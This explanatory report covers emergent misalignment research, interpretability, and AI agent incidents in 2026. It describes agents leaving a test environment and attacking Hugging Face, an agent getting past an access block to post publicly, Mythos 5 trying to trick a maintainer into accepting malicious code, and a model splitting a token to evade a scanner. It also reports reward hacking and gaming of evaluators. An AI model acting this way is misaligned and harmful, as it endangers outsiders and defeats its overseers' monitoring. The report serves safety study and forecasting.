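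Inoculation may leave less misalignment behind in Anthropic's training than in these experiments, because Anthropic's models learned from their own answers and reasoning. When GPT-4.1 learned from its own answers, the inoculating instruction triggered misalignment 11.6 per cent of the time, compared with 21.6 per cent when it learned from another model's. Including reasoning in the training data also reduced misalignment. However, Dubiński and colleagues used only supervised fine-tuning, so they didn't test reinforcement learning directly.

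### How much interpretability explains

Interpretability research tries to explain a model's behaviour by examining its internal activity. To study emergent misalignment, the OpenAI team used a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that splits this activity into a very large number of features, only a few of which are active at once. Researchers work out what a feature represents by looking at the text that activates it most. They can also *steer* the model by strengthening or weakening the feature, then observe how the output changes.

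From 2.1 million features, Wang and colleagues selected the 1,000 whose activity had risen most in the misaligned models and steered the original GPT-4o with each. Ten of them had especially strong effects on misalignment. The strongest was most active on the speech of morally dubious characters, so the team called it the "toxic persona" feature. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. Several of the other nine features represented sarcasm.

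The researchers propose that a model learns to imitate many characters from human writing, and that training on bad answers strengthens the characters who would give them. As a simplified example, suppose a model starts out as 99 per cent helpful assistant and 1 per cent malicious character. The assistant writes code with a security flaw 1 per cent of the time, and the malicious character does so half the time. By Bayes' rule, one flawed answer raises the malicious character's share to 34 per cent, and a second raises it to 96 per cent. If the user asks for flawed code, though, both characters will supply it and the shares stay the same. Training does not literally perform this calculation, but the calculation gives the same pattern as the control conditions and inoculation prompting.

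Vetter and colleagues tested the explanation in four open models. Strengthening one feature in the largest model made 62 per cent of its answers misaligned, a higher share than any of their harmful training had produced. Randomly chosen features almost never had such an effect. Weakening a feature could also reduce a misaligned model's share of misaligned answers to about 1 per cent. These results show that steering the features can cause or suppress misalignment, but not that fine-tuning works mainly through them, because steering may change the features much more than training does.

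Other results from the same study show gaps in the explanation. A feature's rise during training didn't predict how strongly steering it would affect the model, and the features that best produced misalignment were not always good at removing it. Vetter and his co-authors also searched a million web pages for text that activated the harmful features, and found stories about villains and domination. Training on those pages did not reliably make models misaligned, but training on questions and answers that another model had written from the same material did. The harmful content alone was therefore not enough, and nobody yet knows exactly what the question-and-answer form or the other model's phrasing adds.

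The loss of good habits may be part of the cause. Harmful training also weakened features for refusal, empathy and the assistant's identity, and OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* describes such features as counteracting the toxic ones. To explain particular bad answers, Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025) traced them back to the features behind them in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*.

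Such tracing can correct an explanation based on feature labels alone. In one of Anthropic's tests, a software tool returned 492 for a problem whose answer was 491, and Claude Opus 4.6 reported that the tool had returned 491. An attribution graph indicated that the model had already worked out 491 while reading the question, and that this earlier result had overridden the tool's output. Features related to deception were active, which suggested that the model meant to mislead, but they became active after it had written the wrong report, perhaps because it had registered the discrepancy.

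By 2026, interpretability researchers could often give a tested explanation of one behaviour, but they could not explain everything a model had learned. Some have adjusted their aims accordingly. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind describes his team's move towards measurable tasks relevant to safety problems in current models.

### Explaining afterwards and predicting beforehand

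Finding a cause is easier once someone knows which behaviour to explain. The OpenAI team acknowledged that emergent misalignment was a fairly easy case. Other researchers had already discovered it, a standard set of questions revealed it, and the fine-tuning was too brief to change much else in the model.

The team's most promising result for prediction was that the toxic persona feature became more active when only 5 per cent of the training examples were bad, while the model still scored zero on the misalignment test. Models trained on larger shares of bad data did become misaligned. Monitoring this feature could therefore give developers an early warning, but the researchers knew which feature to watch because they had already studied misaligned models. When they ignored the misalignment test and looked only at activity on the training examples, the toxic persona and three sarcasm features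 were still among the 100 features whose activity had risen most, but someone without their knowledge would have had to pick those four out of the hundred.

Anthropic routinely inspects the features that change most between stages of training. This broader search sometimes reveals changes that nobody was looking for, though only after they have happened in a model. It showed that Claude Sonnet 4.5 was becoming much better at recognising tests of its alignment. Anthropic later found nothing especially worrying with the same method in Claude Opus 4.6.

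Developers could catch some defects before training starts. Scoring a few sample texts would reveal a reversed sign, and solving each problem several times would reveal many wrong answer keys. The audit that found the goblins would also have worked on the reward before training, but only if someone had thought to check for goblins. A program could instead test every word for an effect on the reward. With 50,000 words and a 1 per cent significance threshold, it would flag about 500 by chance alone, and staff would also have to work out which of the real effects mattered.

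Jose and Stastny tested whether a model's stated views predict what it will learn. Before reinforcement learning, they trained Llama on about 56,000 synthetic documents that described reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find flaws. The model then spoke favourably of reward hacking, defended this view in debate and approved of its own hacks. But it became more misaligned than models that had never seen the documents, with misalignment scores of 0.37 to 0.55 across training runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for ordinary reward hackers. If its stated views had governed what it learned, they should have protected it as an inoculating instruction does.

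In a second experiment, the documents linked reward hacking with particular ethical positions, and the models adopted those positions after learning to hack, as intended. Jose and Stastny suggest that such documents can create a new association but do not easily override an old one, such as the link between cheating and bad character. Before reinforcement learning, the models in both experiments appeared to have accepted what the documents said, so their answers did not show which attempt would succeed and which would backfire.

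## Incidents with AI agents in 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing left their test environment and entered outside systems, including those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were working on ExploitGym, an evaluation with 898 tasks, in each of which an agent must break into a program through one specified weakness. Nobody had told them to attack anyone outside the test. OpenAI later searched its training records for the causes and published what it found, so the causes of this incident can be traced further back than those of most others.

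METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, sent two staff members to OpenAI with a researcher from the safety group Redwood Research. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, which were supposed to work separately. About 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Roughly 95 per cent of the agents involved were copies of an unreleased research model, and nearly all the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available.

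One agent started the main channel and the others joined after finding it, so these were not 700 independent decisions. If one agent in 10,000 would start such a channel, a test of 1,000 agents would miss the behaviour 90 per cent of the time, but a run of 30,000 would include at least one such agent 95 per cent of the time. Agents that would never start a channel can still use an existing one, which testing agents one at a time would not reveal.

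### Tasks that no model had solved

OpenAI found that no model had produced a correct answer to 198 of the 898 tasks. These tasks made up 22 per cent of the evaluation but 93 per cent of the tasks the agents discussed with one another. If the 93 per cent figure counts each task once, the agents discussed at most about 15 of the 700 tasks some model had solved, and an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one.

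According to METR, ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the tasks are impossible by the intended method. Nobody meant to include impossible tasks, but it is hard to establish in advance whether an attacker can exploit a given weakness. Between them, models had solved all but 22 per cent of the tasks, so if the estimate is right, they must have got correct answers to at least 70 tasks in some other way.

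The 93 per cent figure is consistent with the experiments in which harder tasks raised exploit rates, but it doesn't show that difficulty alone was the cause. Agents stop once they solve their task but may otherwise continue until their budget runs out, so those with unsolved tasks also had more time to explore. OpenAI had given some agents far larger reasoning budgets than its products allow, and participation in the message exchange rose with reasoning effort.

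Spending longer on a task would have this effect even if the agents' inclinations never changed. OpenAI reports no comparison of agents that spent equally long on solvable and unsolvable tasks, which it would need to separate the effect of difficulty from that of time.

### What faulty training tasks had rewarded

The agents had already looked beyond the tools they were given during training two months earlier. On 8 May, an agent had to complete a spreadsheet using files on the internet, but it had no internet access. OpenAI had not meant the task to be impossible. The agent worked on it for a long time and tried and failed to get internet access. Four days later, an agent that needed a missing protein database file left a note asking other agents to upload it. Over the following days, more agents found such notes and added their own.

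Some of this behaviour earned a reward. In one training task, an agent had to publish a post on a practice social media site with an "updated" time of noon on 22 April 2025, but the site didn't let it set the time. The agent explored the rest of the system until it found a way to change the time, and the evaluator rewarded it. In another task, an agent had to recreate a software library by comparing its own outputs with those of a hidden copy. It got access to the hidden copy, submitted a duplicate and was also rewarded. The library task seems to have had an honest solution, so removing every impossible task would not have removed every reward for breaking the rules.

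In both cases, a defect in a task caused a defect in training. To find out how common such behaviour had become, OpenAI reviewed the agents' chains of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out as it works. OpenAI found that out-of-bounds probing had increased during part of a training run that contributed to the research model.

The overall rate of unauthorised messages between agents stayed roughly constant during one run, but the more serious ones, such as those sharing data with other agents, became much more common. OpenAI thinks this behaviour generalised from training in which models collaborated through an official tool. If so, it spread much as the goblins did, from a setting where developers had rewarded it to one where they had not.

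Gui suspected that coding models learn to search for leaked answers in this way, but he had no training records to check. OpenAI's records show that its training rewarded such behaviour and that the behaviour became more common, but not how much of the increase the rewards caused, since a model also finds more unexpected routes as it becomes more capable. OpenAI could test this by training a copy of the model without the faulty tasks, but it reports no such experiment.

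Finding and repairing all the faulty tasks would be difficult. OpenAI already tries to fix them, but its training runs are very large, and a working task can become impossible when a service it depends on fails. Developers also want agents to find efficient shortcuts in many tasks, so they can't penalise every unexpected solution.

### A check that did not exist

Within hours of setting up their main channel, the agents found a way to produce correct answers without doing the tasks. According to METR, they could have submitted these answers for full marks, because OpenAI's scoring program did not check how an agent had obtained its answer. But the agents had read the paper that describes ExploitGym and concluded that the evaluator would also examine their method, so they spent days trying to satisfy or defeat a check that did not exist.

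METR concludes that the attack on Hugging Face grew out of this work, and that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the scoring worked. OpenAI describes them more simply as looking for solutions online. METR's explanation better fits the fact that the agents could already produce the correct answers.

Someone who knew that the agents were pursuing a high score, and exactly how OpenAI assigned it, would have expected them to submit their answers and stop. Predicting what they did also required knowing their mistake. Yudkowsky's prediction that his friend would get him to the airport similarly depended on the friend knowing the city. If the friend is using a wrong map, even a passenger with a correct map can't tell where the two will end up.

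More capable agents might make fewer mistakes of this kind and so become more predictable in this respect. But this mistake came from reading a published description of the evaluation, and skill at breaking into software would not have corrected it. The agents might also have behaved much the same if the check had been real, because they expected it to reject their answers and many of them had tasks they could not do honestly.

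### How far the findings apply elsewhere

OpenAI wanted to measure its models' maximum capabilities, so it ran the tests without the systems that normally block dangerous cybersecurity work. It also gave the agents shorter and more general instructions than its products use. After the incident, OpenAI built an evaluation to measure how often a model breaks into systems outside its task. In preliminary experiments, running the model with the software and instructions used in production could reduce this behaviour more than a hundredfold.

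This is strong evidence that the test conditions mattered, and people who use OpenAI's products should not expect agents to behave as these did. It is weaker evidence that the problem is solved. OpenAI changed the software and the instructions together, so the result doesn't show which helped. The experiment may also have used a different model, since OpenAI's account doesn't name it and METR reports that OpenAI had deactivated the research model and restricted access to it. The reduction depends on a setup that developers may leave out, as OpenAI did here. If a company runs a hundred times as many agents, a hundredfold reduction leaves it with the same expected number of incidents.

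The research model was a prototype that OpenAI did not intend to release. That limits what the incident shows about public models, but GPT-5.6 Sol also took part. Neither report gives the number of copies of each model that OpenAI launched, so GPT-5.6 Sol's 5 per cent share doesn't mean that it was less likely to join.

METR's investigators worked at OpenAI for six days. OpenAI could redact their report and removed some quantities, although METR says the redactions left out nothing important to its conclusions except where the report notes this. The investigators could not read all of the more than 1,000 very long transcripts, so they relied on AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models under investigation. These agents made errors that the investigators caught only later, and METR cannot rule out that the agents were sometimes deceptive. The counts of agents and messages are therefore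 more reliable than the judgements about motives.

METR did not investigate how the behaviour arose in training, so the evidence about faulty tasks comes from OpenAI alone. OpenAI attributes the incident to a "rare and unexpected confluence" of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages between agents. But all three had occurred together in training in May, and by late May an OpenAI team had seen agents exchanging messages and using the internet without permission. OpenAI acknowledges that some early signals could have led it to respond sooner.

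### A public submission against instructions

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an agent that broke out of its restrictions after doing its task well. The agent, an internal model designed to work for very long periods, was attempting the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible, and it found a real improvement. Its instructions were to post the results only to Slack, a workplace messaging service, but the contest's instructions were to submit them on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. The model followed the contest's instructions, spending about an hour finding a way past OpenAI's block on outside access before it made the submission.

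The model had conflicting instructions and followed the ones that should have had less authority, so this case doesn't depend on a faulty score. Forgetting may explain the choice, since OpenAI found that its models became worse at remembering instructions during long runs and behaved better when trained to remember them. But it doesn't explain why the model treated the block as an obstacle instead of a reason to stop.

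Earlier models had given up on the public submission when they could not get past the block. They seem to have misread their instructions in the same way but were not persistent enough to act on the mistake. Counting only successful submissions would have shown a sudden change in behaviour between one model and the next, although the difference was in how far the new model could get. OpenAI's existing tests had not covered this. The company paused access to the model, built new evaluations from the failures, improved the model's training and added a monitor that examines whole runs instead of single actions. It then restored limited access.

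OpenAI closed the submission quickly but could not undo its effects. Six later record-setting entries cited it, including one by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7.

OpenAI published its account on 20 July and reported no serious circumvention since restoring access several weeks earlier. The same day, it linked the intrusion at Hugging Face to its own agents. It later said that its monitoring of models' reasoning had focused on staff coding with them, and less on research runs such as the ExploitGym tests.

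### The UK AI Security Institute's test

On 28 July, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) noticed unusual data transfers from one of its cybersecurity tests. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs by seven models. In ten of them, agents took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. Most of the actions belonged to one long sequence, so counting runs gives a better idea of how often the models misbehaved. Mythos 5 did so in nine of its 43 runs (21 per cent) and Sol in one of its 35. In the most serious case, an agent tried to trick the maintainer of a public software project into accepting malicious code, but the maintainer refused.

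AISI had deliberately given these agents internet access, so they had not escaped. It had also switched off the developers' cybersecurity filters and had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone. Willison found it "entirely unsurprising" that agents attacked real targets under these conditions. That is easier to say in hindsight, and AISI had not expected anything so severe. Even someone who expected an attack would have struggled to predict the victim, because the agent chose its target by mistake.

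As at OpenAI, some of the tasks were faulty. In several runs, a badly configured prompt led the agent to conclude, wrongly, that it could not succeed within the rules. But agents also misbehaved in some runs where they had everything they needed, so they did not misbehave only when a task seemed impossible.

In Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, Ciaran Martin, the first head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, said that people had grouped together incidents with different causes. OpenAI's agents found a way out, Anthropic and Meta accidentally connected their tests to the internet, and AISI connected its test on purpose. Martin thought the common failure was that nobody monitored the agents. The lack of monitoring explains why the behaviour went on for so long, but not why it began.

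To investigate why the attack began, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues replayed the most serious case in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026), using simulated tools so that no real person was at risk. Agents on long tasks work from a summary of their work so far. The AISI researchers took the summary from just before the attack and added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. Mythos 5 continued the attack in every run they observed, however many pieces they added. When they stopped and asked it directly, it answered more often than not that the attack would be harmful and outside the task once they had added about four pieces.

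Adding an explicit instruction not to attack, on top of the 16 other changes, reduced the attacks to three in 25 runs. So the model usually obeyed a prohibition but did not act on the facts that made it necessary.

Anthropic ran its own replays from a particular point in the record. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that Mythos 5 began the attack in 83 per cent of these runs, compared with 0 to 13 per cent for three other models.

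Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that Mythos 5 engaged in "motivated reasoning", favouring whatever conclusion let it continue. For example, it often inferred that the maintainer was an AI agent because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, but human programmers who use such assistants keep the same kind of file. The researchers identified 15 kinds of invalid argument, and all of them supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, whereas random errors would have also supported the opposite conclusion. However, a model's written reasoning may not reveal what caused its behaviour, and in the replay the maintainer was in fact simulated.

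Reasoning of this kind can also mislead a monitor that reads it. According to The Indian Express' *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*, Anthropic said that its internal systems would have flagged the behaviour at once, but that the underlying failures were "not necessarily specific to cyber incidents". Yet Järviniemi and colleagues note that in a separate incident at Anthropic, one of the company's monitors would probably have missed what Mythos 5 did because the model's reasoning made its actions look justified.

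### The same attack in 100 simulated scenarios

Järviniemi and colleagues then tested eight models in 100 simulated scenarios to see how often each would try to deliver an attack to someone outside its task. They also examined the reasons models gave for stopping before that point.

| Model | Runs with an attempted attack | Main reason for stopping |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical barriers |
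| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Harmful or outside the task |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical barriers |

GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 both had an attack rate of zero, but for different reasons. GPT-5.5 mostly stopped because it could not see how to carry out the attack, so a more capable model with the same inclinations might go through with it. The rate did rise in later OpenAI models, to 7 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and 32 per cent for GPT-6 Astra. Among Anthropic's models, it rose from Opus 4.8 to Mythos 5 but fell almost to zero in later releases, so greater capability did not always lead to more attacks.

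The fall may not mean that Anthropic's later models behave better in ordinary use, because they recognised much more often that someone was testing their alignment. Mythos 5 raised this possibility in only 2 per cent of runs. GPT-6 Astra's behaviour is also hard to interpret, because in 89 per cent of its runs it correctly stated that its tools were returning made-up results. It might have acted differently if it had believed that its victims were real.

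### OpenAI's disclosures in September

In September, OpenAI disclosed six more cases of unexpected or concerning behaviour from training and evaluation, and announced a framework for tracking and publishing such cases. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's model used 'jailbreak-like instructions' to ignore constraints* describes several of them. An unreleased research model wrote instructions in its own notes to disregard its usual constraints. During training, GPT-5.6 Sol told itself to invent missing data. Another agent used code to work out the answer to a question and then needed an online source to cite, so it uploaded a file to the public internet without asking the user. The resulting citation gave the answer no independent support.

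These cases show that unexpected behaviour also occurred outside cybersecurity tests, but not how common it was, because OpenAI chose which cases to publish. Lian Jye Su, an analyst at the research firm Omdia, called the framework a step in the right direction but noted that it is internal and voluntary. A count of the runs examined would help in estimating how common the behaviour was, but only if the search was thorough. Anthropic, for example, scanned about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and found three in which Claude models had broken into real systems, then found a fourth among transcripts the scan had missed.

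## Tests of how well AI behaviour can be forecast

Forecasts of an AI system's behaviour can cover its average performance, whether it will gain a new ability, how often a known failure will occur, or what unknown kinds of failure will appear. Developers can forecast average performance well, but their record on new abilities is mixed. A useful method exists for forecasting how often known failures will occur, but it works only if the tests resemble real use. No method can identify an unknown kind of failure in advance.

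### Average performance

Developers first train a language model to predict the next piece of a text. They measure its mistakes by its *loss*, which is lower when the model gives a higher probability to what actually comes next. Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues (2022), in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*, pointed out that the loss falls very smoothly as developers add computing power, data and weights in the right proportions. This relationship is known as a scaling law and usually has the form

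L(N, D) = e + a/N^α + b/D^β.

Here N is the number of weights, D is the amount of training data, and e is the loss that would remain with unlimited weights and data. Developers find the constants by fitting the formula to smaller models. If α is 0.3, ten times as many weights will halve the second term. Ganguli and colleagues at Anthropic thought that scaling laws were making model development more like engineering, because developers could calculate the cost of reaching a given loss before paying for it.

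Scaling laws are easy to get wrong. The two most influential studies, from 2020 and 2022, disagreed about whether the number of weights should grow much faster than the amount of data or at the same rate, and developers who followed the earlier study gave their models too little data. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) attribute the unreliability of small experiments mainly to poorly chosen training settings, such as the size of each adjustment to the weights. They fitted scaling laws to models with 4 to 34 million weights and tested the predictions on a model with 268 million. They could see no law when they tried only four combinations of settings at each size, but found an accurate one when they tried 256. Small models are especially sensitive to these settings, so a forecaster who tunes them carelessly may conclude that no law exists.

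Even a perfect forecast of the loss would be little help in predicting unintended routes to a goal, because the loss is an average over many kinds of text. Suppose one word in a million depends on a particular skill, and a model's probability of getting those words right rises from 1 to 99 per cent. The average loss then falls by less than 0.000005, too little to notice. Ganguli and colleagues compare this to the weather, where a season's average temperature is easier to predict than a given day's.

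### New abilities

Ganguli and colleagues gave several examples of abilities that appeared abruptly. Versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 with fewer than 6 billion weights added three-digit numbers correctly less than 1 per cent of the time, compared with 8 per cent for the version with 13 billion weights and 80 per cent for the one with 175 billion. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) defined an *emergent ability* as one that larger models have and smaller ones lack, so nobody could predict it by extrapolating from the smaller models. If harmless skills such as arithmetic can appear this way, the skill of finding flaws in an evaluator might too.

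Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that many of the jumps come from how researchers score the answers. If an answer has *k* parts and a model gets each part right with probability *p*, it gets the whole answer right with probability of roughly *p*^*k*. As *p* rises steadily, *p*^*k* stays near zero at first and then rises quickly. For a three-digit answer, GPT-3's scores of less than 1 per cent, 8 per cent and 80 per cent correspond to getting each digit right less than 22 per cent, 43 per cent and 93 per cent of the time, which is a more gradual improvement.

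Their evidence supports this explanation in many cases. When they gave GPT-3 models partial credit for nearly correct arithmetic, performance improved smoothly with size. When they used more test questions, they found that even the small models did better than chance. More than 92 per cent of the claims of emergence they examined in BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks, involved one of two all-or-nothing scores.

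However, an all-or-nothing score is often the right one for a dangerous ability. Suppose an agent must complete ten steps correctly to break out of its test environment. If it gets each step right 70 per cent of the time, it will succeed in about 3 per cent of attempts. At 95 per cent per step, it will succeed in 60 per cent. Smooth improvement in each step can therefore still produce a jump in successful escapes. Schaeffer and colleagues' finding would help a forecaster who knew the ten steps and could test each one separately, but it would not help with a route that nobody had considered.

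Later studies found that scoring does not explain every jump. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) cites a 2024 paper, *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, as arguing that some jumps remain under smoother scores. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) offers another explanation, based on training the same model many times from different random starting points. On addition tasks, the results fell into two clusters, one good and one bad, even with a continuous score. Suppose 10 per cent of small models and 70 per cent of large ones land in the good cluster. A developer who trains one model of each size will probably see a sudden jump, even though only the chance of success changed with size. Developers can seldom afford to train their largest model many times, so they may be unable to tell these explanations apart.

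The same survey describes a re-analysis of more than 5,000 open models that found no sharp transition on any of twelve benchmarks. This suggests that abrupt jumps are not typical on standard tests. But if different families of models gain an ability at different sizes, pooling their results can smooth out a jump that each family shows.

Even gradual change is often hard to forecast because it doesn't follow a reliable curve. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025), by Lourie and colleagues, cites an earlier finding that as few as 39 per cent of tasks improve predictably with scale. It reports performance that gets worse before it gets better, shows no trend or suddenly improves, and says that a law found in one experimental setup may not hold in another. The study reused data from two existing projects, so better methods might find more predictable patterns. *Neural Neural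 Scaling Laws* (2026) still describes reliable prediction of performance on particular tasks as a challenge.

More encouragingly, models trained on the same data tend to have the same abilities when they reach the same loss, even if their sizes and designs differ. Lourie and colleagues rely on this to apply lessons from small experiments to larger models. A developer can also use it to predict that a new design will match an existing model trained on the same data to the same loss. But the developer can't use it to predict what a model will be able to do at a loss that no model has yet reached, which is what people worried about new abilities most want to know. Pachocki says that as AI surpasses people in more respects, establishing how capable it already is becomes harder.

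### What a clean test shows

Suppose testers look for a specific failure and see none in 10,000 independent trials. If the true failure rate is *p*, the probability of seeing none is (1 − *p*)^10,000. This probability falls to 5 per cent when *p* is about 3 in 10,000, which is therefore the 95 per cent upper bound on the rate. At that rate, 100 million uses would produce about 30,000 failures.

The true rate may be far below the bound, or even zero, but the test can't distinguish between these possibilities. With a true rate of one in a million, 10,000 trials would show no failures 99 per cent of the time, yet 100 million uses would produce about 100 failures. Those failures would matter far more if each were an attack on somebody's computer than if each were a rude reply.

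### Extrapolating from the worst test results

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to learn more from a test that finds no failures. A model's answers vary at random, so a request that produced a safe answer might produce a harmful one on another try. The researchers, most of them at Anthropic, measured the probability of a harmful answer to each request instead of recording only whether one occurred. They then used the highest of these probabilities to forecast how likely the worst request in a much larger set would be to produce a harmful answer.

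The calculation relies on a regularity in the extremes. If *p* is the chance that a request produces the failure, −ln *p* is large when failure is unlikely and approaches zero as failure becomes certain. Jones and colleagues found that, for the worst request in a set, this quantity tends to shrink by a constant factor each time the set grows tenfold. They estimate the factor from the ten riskiest requests in the test and assume that it stays the same beyond it. With invented numbers, the forecast might look like this:

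| Size of the set | −ln *p* for its worst request | Chance that this request produces the failure |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (measured) | 10 | 0.005% |
| 1,000 (measured) | 5 | 0.7% |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 2.5 | 8% |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 1.25 | 29% |

A tester who tried each of the 1,000 requests once would probably have seen nothing wrong. Yet the forecast is that 100,000 requests will include one that fails more than a quarter of the time.

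Jones and colleagues first applied the method to requests for instructions on making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They generated up to 100,000 requests for each substance and used small samples to forecast the worst request in larger ones. When they extrapolated from 900 requests to 90,000, 86 per cent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across a wider range of models and sample sizes, the figure was 72 per cent.

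The average error in the wider set was 1.7 on a logarithmic scale, or a factor of about 50, so the remaining forecasts, which missed by more than a factor of ten, must typically have missed by a factor of thousands. Most of the probabilities were tiny, however, and the average absolute error was less than two percentage points. Overestimating the risk is safer than underestimating it, and the method underestimated it only 34 per cent of the time, compared with 72 per cent for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the requests.

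A second set of experiments is more relevant to unintended routes. The researchers gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet many standing instructions, such as to act as a health assistant, and asked it multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown or copying itself. Forecasts of its highest chance of choosing the bad option were off by 5 percentage points on average. In the cases that matter most, where no instruction in the test had made the bad option the more likely choice, the error was 14 points, compared with 18 for the simpler method.

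Jones and colleagues acknowledge that answers to such questions may not match what a model does in practice. The UK AI Security Institute's replays support this concern, because Mythos 5 often said when asked that its attack would be harmful, yet carried on with it. The forecasts also reached at most three orders of magnitude beyond the test. Jones and colleagues think the method could extend to billions of requests with only slightly more extrapolation, but going from 1,000 requests to a billion would cover six orders of magnitude, and nobody has checked whether the pattern holds that far.

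### When tests do not resemble use

All of these forecasts assume that test requests come from the same population as requests in actual use. If they don't, a larger test helps little. Suppose that 1 per cent of an AI system's 100 million uses are long, unsupervised tasks, and that it fails in 1 per cent of those, or 10,000 times. A test of only short conversations would reveal none of these failures, however many conversations it included.

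In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) reviewed 19 studies of dangerous behaviour, including reward hacking and deception. Three of the researchers independently rated how well each study's findings would apply outside the experiment, and no study received a high rating. The review covers systems available up to mid-2025, so it doesn't include the incidents of 2026, and some of its ratings are a matter of judgement. Uuk and colleagues point out that the most dangerous behaviours may be impossible to test realistically without taking unacceptable risks. The UK AI Security Institute's test with real internet access is an example of such a risk.

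Even a realistic test can mislead if the model recognises that it is being tested. Suppose a model notices this in 90 per cent of trials and always behaves well when it does. If it completes 10,000 trials without a failure, only 1,000 of them provide evidence of how it behaves in real use. The upper bound on its failure rate then rises from 3 in 10,000 to 3 in 1,000, or from 30,000 to 300,000 failures in 100 million uses. The testers may not know that they need to make this correction.

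Developers can check a model's written reasoning for signs that it recognises a test, as the UK researchers did when they found that GPT-6 Astra usually identified its tools' results as made up. Pachocki reports that OpenAI is becoming less able to rely on such reasoning, because models are getting better at manipulating it and can do more without writing anything down. The fact that a model rarely writes that it suspects a test will therefore become weaker evidence that it believed the test was real use.

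Forecasts can also fail because a model's tendency to exploit one kind of flaw can be a poor guide to whether it will exploit another. In Roth and colleagues' text games, the correlation between how often a model opened a planted answer file and how often it read its opponent's private instructions is only about 0.18 across the 12 models. Twelve models are too few for a precise figure, but a forecaster who used the first exploit to predict how the models would rank on the second would have been badly wrong.

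### Evaluations built from use and incidents

One remedy, suggested by Jones and colleagues, is to draw test cases from past requests or a small trial release, and then update the forecast while the model is in use. The same calculation could estimate how much longer a developer can keep running the model before the risk becomes too high. Using real requests would make the tests more realistic, but past requests do not include uses that people have not yet invented, and people who want to misuse a model will change their requests when the old ones stop working.

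Another remedy is to turn each incident into a new evaluation. OpenAI did this after its long-running model got past the company's block on outside access. In another case, the model tried to recover other systems' private solutions to a problem. A scanner detected an access token, a kind of password for software, and blocked the attempt. The model then split the token into two pieces, disguised them and put them back together while its program was running. Tests of single actions would have given OpenAI little warning, because each step could look harmless on its own.

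OpenAI reports that models that did better on evaluations built from such failures also behaved more safely in real use. This is the right kind of evidence because it connects test scores to later behaviour, but the company gives no numbers. A useful check would build the evaluations from one month's incidents and measure how well the results predict the next month's.

OpenAI also replayed a small set of internal tasks in which the model had previously misbehaved, this time with new safeguards. The safeguards caught considerably more of its unwanted actions than before, and OpenAI rated all the missed ones low severity. One of these was a command that would have stopped every program the model had permission to stop on that machine, but it timed out before running. That rating may be reasonable, but the outcome depended partly on luck.

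The replay tested whether the safeguards could catch known kinds of misbehaviour, not whether OpenAI could forecast new ones. OpenAI does not report how many actions the safeguards caught and missed. These numbers matter because a small test can't rule out a substantial miss rate. If the model had attempted 20 serious violations and the safeguards had caught them all, for example, one could say with 95 per cent confidence only that they would miss no more than 14 per cent of similar ones. OpenAI concludes that no fixed set of evaluations can anticipate every behaviour, so it combines testing with limited releases, close monitoring and the ability to withdraw a model.

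### Failures nobody has thought of

Jones and colleagues' method needs a definition of the failure so that a program can check each answer for it. It could not have forecast the spread of goblins through ChatGPT, because nobody would have thought to define that failure beforehand. Ganguli and colleagues had described the underlying difficulty in 2022. Language models accept any input, so an ability may stay unknown until somebody happens to enter something that reveals it. Their example was AI Dungeon, a fantasy role-playing game built on GPT-3. Players found that they could get it to discuss any subject, so the game gave them access to everything GPT-3 could do.

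Developers can sometimes forecast how often new kinds of failure will appear. The Good–Turing estimate, which biologists use to judge how many species they have yet to find, does this by counting the kinds that have appeared exactly once. If reviewers sort the failures in 10,000 runs and find 12 kinds that each occurred once, the chance that the next run will contain a new kind is about 12 in 10,000. This could help a developer decide whether to keep looking. But the estimate assumes that future runs resemble past ones, and it doesn't predict what the new failures will be or how much harm they will do.

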